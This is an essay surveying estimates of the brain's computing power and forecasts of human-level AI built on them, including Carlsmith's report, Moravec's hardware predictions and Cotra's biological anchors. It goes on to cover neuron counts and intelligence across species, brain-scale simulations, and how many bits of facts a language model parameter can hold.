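Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after talking to more than 30 experts. His main approach, the mechanistic method, starts from the brain's signals. A neuron sends spikes to other neurons through connections called synapses. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron sends a spike too.

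The cost of passing signals through synapses is therefore

$$\text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike}$$

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. He bases the firing rates mainly on limits to the brain's energy use. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

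The third number, the FLOP needed for each spike at a synapse, is the most debatable. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount (the strength of the synapse) to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. But a real synapse releases its chemicals with a certain probability, and its effect rises and fades over time. One engineer budgeted 40 FLOP for the fading alone, so Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure. Multiplying the three numbers gives a range from 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

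A simulation of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. This can take a lot of computation even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, because the simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes arrive. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, which raises the total to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

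Learning changes the strength of the synapses, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for this, partly because training an artificial network takes only a few times as much computing per example as running it. He expects slower signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little. All these estimates fall in roughly the same range, so adding them together leaves the range almost unchanged.

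Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder could work out a number of bricks that would be enough without learning whether a better design would need far fewer.

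### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from disagreements about the input numbers. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Replacing the 200 with Carlsmith's firing rates gives between 10^13 and 10^14.

A larger part of the difference between estimates comes from how they count operations. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulations update every synapse at every time step. At one update per millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even if each update takes a single operation. The two methods could therefore give different totals for the same brain activity.

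The hardest disagreement is over how much biological detail matters. A neuron receives its signals on branching fibers called dendrites, where inputs on the same branch can strengthen or weaken each other. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would require about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed one type of synaptic receptor from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

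Carlsmith replies that the researchers themselves thought a smaller network might be enough, and that the computing needed to predict something is different from the computing that thing performs. A hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though a supercomputer may struggle to predict one. He also passes on an argument from Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, that the shape of dendrites limits what they can compute. The argument counts one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear step. A neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 FLOP if it adds them all at once, or 1,120 if ten branches each process 100 inputs first. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most heavily branched neuron needs only about 11 times as many FLOP as one that adds everything at once. That is reassuring if the simulation already updates every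 synapse at every step, but less so under Carlsmith's own accounting, where the branches might need updating a thousand times a second while hardly any spikes arrive.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate a brain in real time at each of many levels of detail, instead of choosing one. Carlsmith reports their figures, and so does Grace in a 2015 blog post on the price of brain-like hardware.

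| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random movements of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most participants thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism, two levels whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. The estimates for each level are also uncertain. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons looks ten times too low by the method used for the table's other entries.

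The largest figures estimate the computing needed to copy the brain's mechanism, while Moravec was only trying to match its function. His 100 million MIPS works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too little to simulate a real one. He assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Matching a function can take far less computing than simulating the mechanism. No existing computer could simulate every atom in a pocket calculator, but a few instructions are enough to do its sums.

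Landauer's principle gives a reason to think that the brain's function needs much less computing than the figures in the lower rows of the table. It states that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (Sandberg's published limit, which Carlsmith cites, is about twice as high.) Nearly all the operations in a simulation at 10^43 FLOP/s would therefore go to details that the brain can't be using to compute. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but several of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in it.

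A last method starts from communication, because moving data can limit a computer more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts estimated that the brain's signals cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections each second. Computers that follow links in a large network tend to do about 500 FLOP for every link they cross. If brains had the same ratio, they would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have this ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

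These methods can't settle the question, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the older estimates multiply the same few numbers. Neuroscientists also lack a good way to test them. When two researchers used the standard techniques of neuroscience to study a simple computer chip, they could not work out how it processed information, although they could observe every part of it. Carlsmith's range is the best available guide to the computing needed to match what the brain does. Copying how the brain does it would probably take far more.

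### Moravec's forecasts against the price of hardware

A forecast of human-equivalent hardware combines an estimate of the brain's computing power with a trend in computing prices. In the 1976 essay, Moravec started from a small machine that he priced at $1,000 and rated slightly below a PDP-10. He estimated that matching a brain would take a million of these machines, a thousand times as many as a million dollars would buy. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 over the next five years, because cheap processors were about to enter stoves, cars and televisions, and by the usual factor of ten in the five years after that. A million dollars would then buy enough computing to match a human brain in 1986.

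Computing did not become a thousand times cheaper by 1986. In Nordhaus's series, it became only about eight times cheaper between 1975 and 1985. A million PDP-10s together run at about a million MIPS, and in 1998 Moravec wrote that a supercomputer with a few million MIPS still cost tens of millions of dollars. By 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and did over 10^13 operations per second. So the million-dollar machine of the 1976 forecast arrived between 1998 and 2004, twelve to eighteen years late.

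His later forecasts did much better.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Price | Expected | Hardware arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | 1998–2004 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer | about 20 years later | by 1998 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | not yet |

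Moravec's forecast from the 1980s came true early. In 2020 Carlsmith listed Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, which is ten times the speed Moravec had predicted for that price, before allowing for inflation.

The GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for games that Nvidia launched in January 2025, is a suitable test of the 1998 forecast. Its list price was $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 1998 dollars, and its peak speed is about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32 bits. An instruction is not a FLOP, but the card reaches Moravec's 100 million MIPS even if the two are counted as equal, and a conversion formula by Sandberg and Bostrom, which Grace applies, lowers the target to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Shops often charged more than the list price, and the card needs a computer around it. Still, it is impressive to forecast a price 27 years ahead to within a factor of two or three. Moravec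 had lost some confidence in the forecast by 2009. Grace quotes him as saying that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

Kurzweil's forecast failed on his own figures, because the same card is about 200 times slower than the forecast required, and using lower precision makes up only part of the difference. But his estimate assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection. The card would be fast enough with the lower firing rates that Carlsmith prefers.

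Grace made a similar calculation for the more demanding estimates. She put the price of computing in 2015 at 10^-13 dollars for an hour of one FLOP/s and assumed that it would fall tenfold every four years. The cost of simulating a brain at the level of individual spikes, assumed to take 10^18 FLOP/s, would fall from $100,000 an hour to $100 an hour in about 2027. An H100 that costs $26,000 and works for three years provides 10^15 FLOP/s for about a dollar an hour, before electricity, so 10^18 FLOP/s would cost about $1,000 an hour. That is about three times the price her trend implied for 2025.

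### What follows from cheap hardware

By Moravec's estimate, a good gaming computer is now as fast as a human brain. No program that runs on a single gaming graphics card matches people in every kind of mental task, and the leading AI systems run on many larger chips in data centers.

One explanation is memory. Moravec thought that a brain needs memory in proportion to its speed. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little. Moravec had observed that computers kept a steady ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS, and he expected buyers to go on demanding it, but graphics chips broke the pattern. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimates. A single H100 reaches his middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, but holding the brain's connections at one byte per synapse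 would take at least 1,250 H100s, so matching the brain's memory at that speed is still much more expensive than matching its speed alone.

It is also possible that the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s or more, in which case the hardware is still expensive and the effects of its arrival have not been tested. Grace noted that the implications depend on which estimate is right. If the world had passed human-level hardware without incident, that would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

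Moravec's threshold of $1,000 makes this problem worse for his argument. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine equivalent to a brain, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour but could earn several hundred times as much. An employer would pay about a million dollars for a machine that could replace a person around the clock. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware became competitive with a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, but nothing close to a human-level machine appeared for several years afterwards. If his estimate is right, hardware fast enough to run a mind was not enough to produce one, as McCarthy had said in his reply to the original essay.

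In 1998 Moravec suggested that robots' learning could be done by large computers at the factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of a robot's own, which would process the training examples and copy the results into every robot. He was right about this arrangement but greatly underestimated the ratio. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as the graphics card would need about 160 years to train Grok 4.

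### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built her forecast on this difference. In her 2020 draft report, usually called "biological anchors", she asked when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computing such a model would need to run, then used biology and scaling laws to estimate how much computing it would need for training.

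The simplest anchor is the computing a brain does in a human lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest anchor is evolution, which had to produce a brain capable of learning. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. Other anchors fall between these two. They start from a neural network that needs about as much computing to run as a brain, and extrapolate how much data it would need.

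The 20-token rule gives a rough idea of where these fall, although Cotra used different constants. Suppose a network spends 10^15 FLOP on each step. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it has 5 × 10^14 parameters, so it needs 10^16 training examples. The cost of training is

$$C \approx 6 \times (5 \times 10^{14}) \times 10^{16} = 3 \times 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 30 million times the lifetime figure, though both use the same estimate of the brain's computing. If each example took an hour of activity rather than a single step to produce a useful signal, even more computing would be needed. Cotra treated the length of such tasks as one of her main uncertainties.

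She gave each anchor a probability, then projected the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her median date was about 2050.

Developers have since passed every version of the lifetime anchor without producing a system that matches people at everything, so a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough with the methods of the 2020s. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about a third of 10^24 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times a lifetime's computing. Even the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, gives 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds, which is less than Grok 4 took. The evolution anchor is so far out of reach that it mostly serves as an upper limit.

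The main objection to the approach is that brains and computers use their resources differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued this at length in 2021. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He thought a comparison of operations was no better justified. Evolution found its designs by blind trial, engineers work by other means, and one good idea can change the amount of computing a task needs by orders of magnitude. On this view, the 10^41 figure measures evolution's wastefulness and is little help in predicting how much computing engineers will waste.

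Cotra's forecast allowed for better algorithms, but only as a steady improvement on present methods. A better defense is that the comparison with the brain may hold for some tasks. Paul Christiano, another advisor to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do some tasks with methods that are close to the most efficient possible and that use most of its resources. If so, no program could do everything a brain does with much less computing. Nobody has proved this of any particular task. Without such a proof, the anchors show how much computing might be enough, but they are weak evidence that less would fail.

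In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would count as transformative, a lower threshold than she had used before. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a larger forecasting model that kept an estimate of the computing needed for training as one input. In it, AI systems speed up AI research as they gradually take over tasks, so the date depends on this feedback as well as on hardware.

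The forecast moved by ten years within two years because the definition of its target changed, while the estimate of how much computing the brain does stayed the same. This shows how little the biology constrained the forecast.

### Forecasts without the brain

Many current forecasts are based on measurements of what AI systems can do. In one common method, researchers give people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the people take. They then find the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time, plot it against the system's release date, and extend the trend until it reaches projects of weeks or months. Other forecasters model how much AI already speeds up AI research, or survey experts.

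Computing still matters in these forecasts, because a trend in performance may not continue if training compute grows more slowly. But they do not require an estimate of the brain's computing, and developers can compare them with new systems every few months, whereas nobody could check Moravec's estimate. The tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, but much human work has neither, so a forecaster must still judge what length of task an AI system needs to complete before it can do a person's job.

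## Brain size and intelligence in animals and in simulated brains

A large brain does not guarantee intelligence, either in animals or in simulations. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people. Ravens have about a fortieth as many as people, yet they match great apes on some tests. Among people, brain volume accounts for only about 4 to 6% of the variation in test scores. The largest simulations have had more neurons than a human brain but have shown no intelligent behavior, mainly because their wiring was generic and they had learned nothing.

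### Moravec's hundred billion neurons

In 1976 Moravec wrote that all animals with near-human intelligence have nervous systems of about a hundred billion neurons. He thought seeing images required a billion neurons, while a thousand were enough for a slug or a worm. If he was right, anyone building an intelligent machine had a size to aim for.

His own examples fit the rule poorly. He wrote that crows and ravens were notable for outwitting people, and that some birds had reached the intellectual level of the highest mammals, although flight limits the size of their brains.

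Reliable counts came much later, mostly from the isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. Researchers grind a piece of brain in detergent to free the cell nuclei, then stir the liquid to spread them evenly. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale the count up to the total volume. A stain that marks only neurons shows what share of the nuclei are neuronal.

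| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 57.5 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | roughly 30 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion (equivalent region) | 2.2 billion |

Moravec's rule is nearly right for humans. The elephant has far more neurons than the rule requires, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human cortex but has only a third as many neurons.

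Many researchers therefore argue that cortical neurons are the ones that matter for intelligence, and by that count people come first in the table. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that the extra cerebellar neurons of some animals serve movement and the senses, such as controlling the elephant's trunk. This is reasonable but unproven. The match between cortical neurons and intelligence is also less impressive if researchers prefer the cortical count partly because elephants rank above people on the total count.

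### How many neurons whales have

Whales may also be a problem for the cortical count. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, a study of ten long-finned pilot whales, reported an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That is more than twice the human figure in the table. An earlier study found 12.8 billion in the minke whale.

Both studies used stereology, in which researchers count cells inside small frames placed on thin slices of brain and scale up the result. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead used the isotropic fractionator on half a minke whale's brain, including 148 blocks of cortex, and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier figure.

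They blame the difference on undersampling. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate at less than one neuron per frame. Other brain cells are much more common in whale cortex, so the same frames should have given a good count of those. The two studies roughly agree on these cells: the earlier one found 98 billion supporting cells called glia, and the new count implies about 89 billion after subtracting the cells of blood vessels.

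This is a good argument, but the new figure comes from a single whale. Earlier direct counts in the fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortical gray matter, compared with about 2,400 in this minke. At the higher density, the minke would have about 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons, half as many as a person. Nobody has applied the new method to a pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict 3 billion for a closely related species, using a formula based on brain mass. The corresponding formula for primates predicts 24.5 billion for people, who have 16.3 billion. A prediction of this kind can therefore be about 50% too high, but an error of more than tenfold would be surprising.

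### What predicts performance across species

The best-known comparison of self-control in animals tested 567 individuals from 36 species on two tasks, which *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched somebody move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and the size of the animals' social groups predicted it poorly.

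The result may hold only for monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that no other group beat chance on the task with the moved food, and that brain size was related to performance only in monkeys and apes. But the reanalysis included only three species of birds and one of rodents, too few to show much about either group.

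Crows are a stronger counterexample. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that they did as well as great apes at holding back from reaching directly. This task tests only the ability to suppress a movement, which is a small part of intelligence, but *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a broader set of tests.

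Neuron counts help explain how birds with small brains can be intelligent. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reported that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Large parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives ranges of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds. It describes these as forebrain neurons, but the counts are for the whole brain. A raven still has at most a fifth as many neurons as a chimpanzee in the comparable region, so neuron counts are only part of the explanation.

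The density of neurons may matter as well as their number. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022) combined 49 studies of how well animals tell quantities apart, covering 672 animals from 33 species, in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*. They assumed that an animal represents a number $n$ with a random error whose standard deviation is $wn$, and estimated $w$ for each species, allowing for how closely the species are related. An animal with $w = 0.2$ can reliably tell 10 items from 12, while one with $w = 0.5$ can reliably tell 10 items only from 15 or more.

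Species with more densely packed cortical neurons had lower values of $w$, and density was among the best predictors tested. Relative brain volume had a weaker effect, and the number of neurons in the cerebellum had none. However, only 12 species had directly measured neuron counts. The counts for the other primates were estimated from brain mass, and those species could not be included in the density analysis.

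In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) call neuron counts noisy predictors of cognition. They calculate that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and 60% among birds, so a larger count may partly reflect the demands of a larger body. But body mass can't fully explain neuron counts, since gorillas usually weigh more than people and have about half as many cortical neurons.

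In an earlier paper, Caspar and colleagues argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being smarter. They retracted that argument after the count of cortical neurons in the minke whale. The elephant's total neuron count still supports a similar point about whole brains.

Wiring also differs between species, though no simple number measures it. In parrots, the circuit linking the forebrain to the cerebellum through the midbrain resembles the one in primates. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, their equivalent of the cortex, for every neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. Minke whales' cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer points for receiving signals than those of giraffes, so a whale neuron may do less than a giraffe neuron.

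Neuron counts are a poor measure of network size for comparing brains with artificial networks, whose parameters correspond mostly to connections. A species with fewer neurons than another could still have more synapses. Even a raven would have about two trillion synapses if each of its neurons had a thousand.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object to treating the brain as an "onboard computer" whose volume or neuron count indicates its general capacity. In their view, an animal's thinking is tied to its body and senses, so the same amount of brain tissue can support quite different abilities. This view makes a single ranking of species by intelligence doubtful. It also implies that the crow results show skill at particular tasks and can't place crows on a scale between monkeys and people.

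### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids many of these problems, since they have similar bodies and similarly organized brains. In the largest single study, Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used brain scans from 13,608 people in the UK Biobank health project and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on a short reasoning test. An earlier review of 88 studies by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24.

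Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in IQ scores that brain size accounts for, 3.6% and 5.8%. A person whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average would on average score about three IQ points higher. More than 90% of the variation in scores comes from other factors, including education, health, the details of people's brains and errors in the tests.

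The true correlation is probably higher. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and lasts two minutes, and noise in a test lowers the measured correlation. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates (2017) estimated a correlation of about 0.4 for studies with the best tests, after statistical corrections. A correlation of that size would still leave 84% of the variation unexplained.

A correlation also can't show that extra volume causes the higher scores. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, yet men and women hardly differ in average intelligence scores. Volume is also only a rough guide to the number of neurons. Caspar and colleagues describe the evidence on whether neuron number affects intelligence within a species as equivocal. Researchers have found an effect in guppies bred for larger brains but none in laboratory mice. Studies of people, which have to estimate the number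 indirectly, suggest a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

### Simulations the size of a brain

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich used his simplified neuron model to simulate a brain with 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. Simulating one second took 50 days on 27 processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The network produced rhythms like those in recordings of real brains.

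Storing 10^15 connection strengths would have taken thousands of terabytes of memory, so Izhikevich's program regenerated the connections each time it used them. A network run this way can't learn, because the program doesn't keep any changes to the connections.

Later teams had supercomputers.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 27 processors | 50 days |
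| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | roughly ten minutes |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million processor cores | 26 minutes |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | one to two minutes |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | most of the machine | about half a minute |

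IBM announced that its 2009 network exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led a rival project, publicly called the claim a hoax and wrote that the network was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. IBM's 2012 network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain, though fewer synapses, and IBM said it was not a realistic simulation of one.

The Fugaku model represents the whole cortex of a mouse and is used to study how activity spreads, for example during a seizure. Fugaku is about 40 times as fast as the K computer, but the network simulated on K had nearly 200 times as many neurons. This is partly because the Fugaku team simulated each neuron as a branching structure with many separate parts. In late 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany reported that a simpler type of network could scale to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the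 size of the human cerebral cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer.

None of these networks showed intelligent behavior, and their builders did not expect any. The neurons simulated on the K computer were connected at random, because the project was a test of the simulation software. IBM's 2012 network followed a map of the connections between regions of a macaque's brain, but such a map doesn't specify how individual neurons connect. The Fudan team used brain scans to set the connections between regions and adjusted the model until its activity resembled a real person's scans. Matching a brain's overall activity is much easier than doing what the brain does, because many different networks can produce the same average activity.

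Some of the networks, including IBM's from 2009, had synapses that could change. But they ran for only seconds of simulated time, which is far too short to learn much, and nobody gave them a task to learn.

In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo built Spaun, a network of 2.5 million simulated neurons with a camera-like eye and a simulated arm. It could recognize handwritten digits, remember lists, answer simple questions about them and complete patterns like those in intelligence tests, writing its answers with the arm. IBM's network of the same year had about 200,000 times as many neurons but could do none of this. Spaun's abilities came mostly from its designers, who had calculated the connection strengths so that each group of neurons performed a chosen function. It could not learn an entirely new kind of task.

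### The worm and the fly

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Any laptop can simulate that many neurons. But forty years later, no simulation fully reproduces the worm's behavior, even though the OpenWorm project has worked on one since 2011.

The difficulty is that White's team made the map from electron microscope images, which show where two neurons touch but not how strong the connection is. The images also don't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The map also omits the chemicals that neurons release, which can act on other neurons without a direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because of these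 chemical signals.

A partial model from 2024 combined 136 of the worm's neurons with a simulated body. Its builders adjusted the connections until the network's activity matched recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moved toward food in a zigzag, much as a real one does. This is good progress on one behavior, and it came from measurements and fitting rather than from adding neurons.

In 2024, researchers finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same very simple model. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used the chemicals each neuron releases to predict whether it would excite or inhibit others. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation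 correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding. The simulation had no training, but evolution and development had already shaped the wiring it copied.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They trained it to detect movement in videos, using gradient descent to adjust the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses. The trained network's neurons behaved like the fly's in many ways that the training had not targeted. In both fly models, knowing which neurons connect mattered far more than the number of neurons.

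### The missing training

Someone who believes in scale can fairly reply that the giant simulations were never trained, so their failure is weak evidence about large networks that are. An untrained artificial network is also useless, but that doesn't mean training a large one is pointless.

Training the simulations would also have been impractically slow. A billion seconds of experience, about 32 years, would have taken IBM's 2012 network some 49,000 years and Izhikevich's about 137 million. Gradient descent also doesn't work directly on neurons that either fire or don't, because a small change in the strength of a connection usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires, and occasionally flips it abruptly. Researchers have ways around this, but they had not applied them to networks of this size.

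But anyone who makes this reply accepts that size is not sufficient. If 530 billion neurons do nothing useful without the right connections or a way to learn them, a forecast based only on the number of neurons leaves out most of the problem. These simulations did not test the remaining claim, that size together with training and data is enough.

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human brain, but elephants are not more intelligent than people by any usual test. Lack of training can't explain this, because the elephant's brain has a long evolutionary history and learns from decades of experience. A defender of scale could answer that the elephant's neurons are in the wrong part of the brain, that they have fewer useful connections, or that elephants have less to learn from without language. Any of these may be true, but they are all explanations based on something other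 than the total number of neurons.

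## Whether intelligence needs a large network

A network that has to recall a vast number of facts without looking them up must be large, and better methods have not changed that. In reasoning, however, developers keep matching the scores of older networks with much smaller ones, and nobody knows how much smaller they can get. But small networks with broad abilities have so far taken enormous amounts of compute to train, and many of them were trained using larger networks.

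### Making the claim exact

The claim that intelligence needs a large network is too vague to test as it stands, because it leaves open which tasks count and how the network is allowed to work. Reciting the birth dates of a million people takes far more storage than sorting a list. A network that must answer at once may have to be larger than one that can write notes, look things up and use a calculator.

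Finding an intelligent network may also take much more computing than running it. A network with a billion parameters might be able to do everything a person can, even if developers could find the right parameters only by first training a network a thousand times as large. Such a small network would support McCarthy's claim that the machines of 1976 might be enough, however much computing it took to find.

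In this section, a large network has more than 100 billion parameters, as GPT-3 does. A small network has fewer than 10 billion, which fit on a single gaming graphics card when each is stored in 16 bits.

### How many facts a parameter can hold

The strongest argument for a minimum size is a counting argument. A network with N parameters of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings. Different bodies of facts need different settings, so a network can't reliably store B bits of arbitrary facts unless bN is at least B. At 16-bit precision, no training method can store more than 16 bits per parameter.

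Real networks store much less. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote short biographies containing these facts and trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. Because the facts were random, the networks could not predict them from a pattern, so the loss on the relevant words showed how many bits the networks had stored.

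The networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and none stored more than 2.3. The number of layers and their width made little difference. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 lost almost no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter.

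Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies and measured how much a trained network helped to compress them. They found about 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit, which they round to 3.6, so doubling the precision added only 9%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave 0.78 bits per parameter. The capacity of a parameter therefore differs by a factor of about five depending on the set-up.

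These figures make it possible to calculate the network size for a given body of facts. Each invented person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, which makes

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6\ \text{bits}$$

The same facts about 8 billion people would come to 3.8 × 10^11 bits.

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Parameters for 8 billion people |
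|---|---|---|
| 16 | absolute limit at 16-bit precision | 24 billion |
| 3.6 | random strings | 106 billion |
| 2 | biographies, 1,000 exposures | 190 billion |
| 1 | biographies, 100 exposures | 381 billion |
| 0.78 | random labels | 488 billion |

Training would also take a lot of computation. A biography is roughly 75 tokens, so showing each one to the 190-billion-parameter network 1,000 times would take about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimated total for training Grok 4.

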